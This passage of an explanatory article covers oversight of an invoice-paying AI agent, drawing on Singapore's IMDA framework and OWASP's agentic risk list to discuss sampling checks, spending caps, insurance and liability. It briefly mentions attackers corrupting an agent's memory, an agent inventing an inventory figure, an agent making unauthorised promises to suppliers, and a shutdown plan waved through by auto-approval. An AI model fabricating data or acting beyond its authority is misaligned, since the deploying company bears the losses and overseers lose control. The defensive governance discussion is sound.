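To get 97% of payment lists right, the manager would have to check at least 89% of them ((0.97 − 0.92) ÷ (0.08 × 0.7) ≈ 0.89). To reach 98%, she would have to check 107%, so even checking every list wouldn't be enough, and she would need a better check or a clearer instruction. The formula assumes she chooses the lists to check at random. If she checks only weeks with open credit notes, she can get the same result with much less work, at least for that gap.

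The catch rate itself may change. Loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee agents was the second-largest group in La Malfa and colleagues' scenarios, at 21.3%. A clerk who no longer prepares payments may gradually forget what a correct list looks like. The manager can test for this by occasionally putting a known mistake into a list before the clerk reviews it and seeing whether he finds it. This test is more informative than the share of payments he rejects, which IMDA suggests tracking. A low share may mean he approves everything without looking, as the framework warns, or it may mean the agent is doing well.

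### What official guidance covers

Singapore's framework covers innocent mistakes as well as attacks. IMDA lists misreading the user's intent among the ways an agent's plan can go wrong, and it warns that one mistake can grow over later steps. In its example, an agent makes up a company's inventory figure, and later orders are far too large or too small.

The framework suggests catching misreadings by telling the agent to summarise its understanding of the task and ask for clarification before it starts. This works when the misreading appears in the summary. But "I will pay the approved invoices that are due this week" would look fine to the manager, although it leaves out credit notes, as her instruction did. The summary would be more useful if the agent had to state how it would treat each gap in the register.

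The framework also recommends limits that software enforces over limits that the agent only reads about. In another of its case studies, the company Terminal 3 runs a payroll agent whose monthly bank transfer is capped at the total of base salaries plus a margin. Hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority. Such a cap protects well against a very large mistake but does little about small ones. If the manager expected to pay 60 suppliers €4,000 each and set the weekly cap 5% above the total, the agent could make 23 overpayments of €500 without reaching it.

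IMDA lists factors that make an agent riskier, such as hard-to-reverse actions, complex tasks and wide freedom to decide, but leaves organisations to quantify them. The systemic risks it lists include pricing agents at different companies drifting towards the same high prices, but not unconnected companies making the same mistake because they use the same model. An organisation that follows the framework closely could still miss that second risk.

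Guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, focuses more on attacks. OWASP (2025) describes its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as a list of the most critical security risks from agents, and its scoring system for such risks includes example attack scenarios for each one. In the summary by Tenable, a security company, in its *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025), the entry on corrupted memory concerns malicious people who alter what an agent remembers. The invoice agent's "pay in full" note does much the same damage, but the agent wrote it in good faith.

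The entry on cascading failures is the closest to this problem. When OWASP announced the list, it described these failures as false signals that spread through automated pipelines with escalating impact. Tenable says they can start with a single error. According to Snyk, the entry is about how a fault spreads between agents, work sessions or systems, whatever caused it. Snyk adds that the original fault may be a hallucinated decision or a malicious prompt. A wrong guess that passes from one week's payment job to the next would therefore fall under this entry.

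Several of Snyk's remedies also apply to wrong guesses. One is to decide which actions an agent may take without approval by how much damage they could cause, rather than by a label such as "low risk". In the server example, the plan to shut down capacity went through because a rule automatically approved anything labelled a low-risk efficiency improvement, and no human read the plan. At the manager's company, the label "routine supplier payment" could let a payment through in the same way.

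Security reviews could help with innocent mistakes if reviewers widened them slightly. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data could move through a system. The same map would show everywhere an assumed value could go. A company that has already drawn one to defend against attackers could mark the agent's guesses on it with little extra work.

### Who pays for a wrong guess

Under Singapore's framework, organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, a legal summary of the first version. The manager should therefore plan on her company bearing the loss unless a contract or insurance policy clearly provides otherwise.

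IMDA advises organisations to check how their contracts with AI suppliers divide responsibility, particularly for security, performance and data protection. A wrong guess may fall outside all three. Nobody broke into the accounting system, no data leaked, and the agent paid the approved invoices as the manager had asked, so the supplier could reasonably say that its product had worked. The manager would have a stronger claim if the contract specified what the agent must do when an instruction leaves something out, such as record every assumption that affects an amount.

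The company's insurance may have a similar hole, so she should put some specific questions to the insurer and get the answers in writing:

- Does the policy cover a loss when there was no attack and no employee made a mistake?
- Is a series of wrong payments one claim or many? Suppose the company has to bear the first €1,000 of every claim, and a saved note causes 32 losses of €200. If they count as one claim, the insurer pays €5,400. If they count as 32 claims, it pays nothing.
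- If the agent promises a supplier something that nobody authorised and the company has to honour it, does the policy pay?
- Does the company have to tell the insurer when the agent's model changes?

A lawyer would need to judge whether the company has to honour such a promise. The answer may depend on the country, the contract and what the supplier could reasonably have believed about the agent's authority.

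Yan and colleagues note that research on cyber insurance began using models of contagion, in which one incident makes others more likely, relatively recently. These models suit an attack that spreads from one company to another. But the same guess can harm 1,000 companies in the same week without spreading between them, and an insurer that looked only for contagion would treat them as 1,000 separate risks. The insurer could limit its exposure by recording which model and accounting product each customer's agent uses, and capping its total cover for any one combination.
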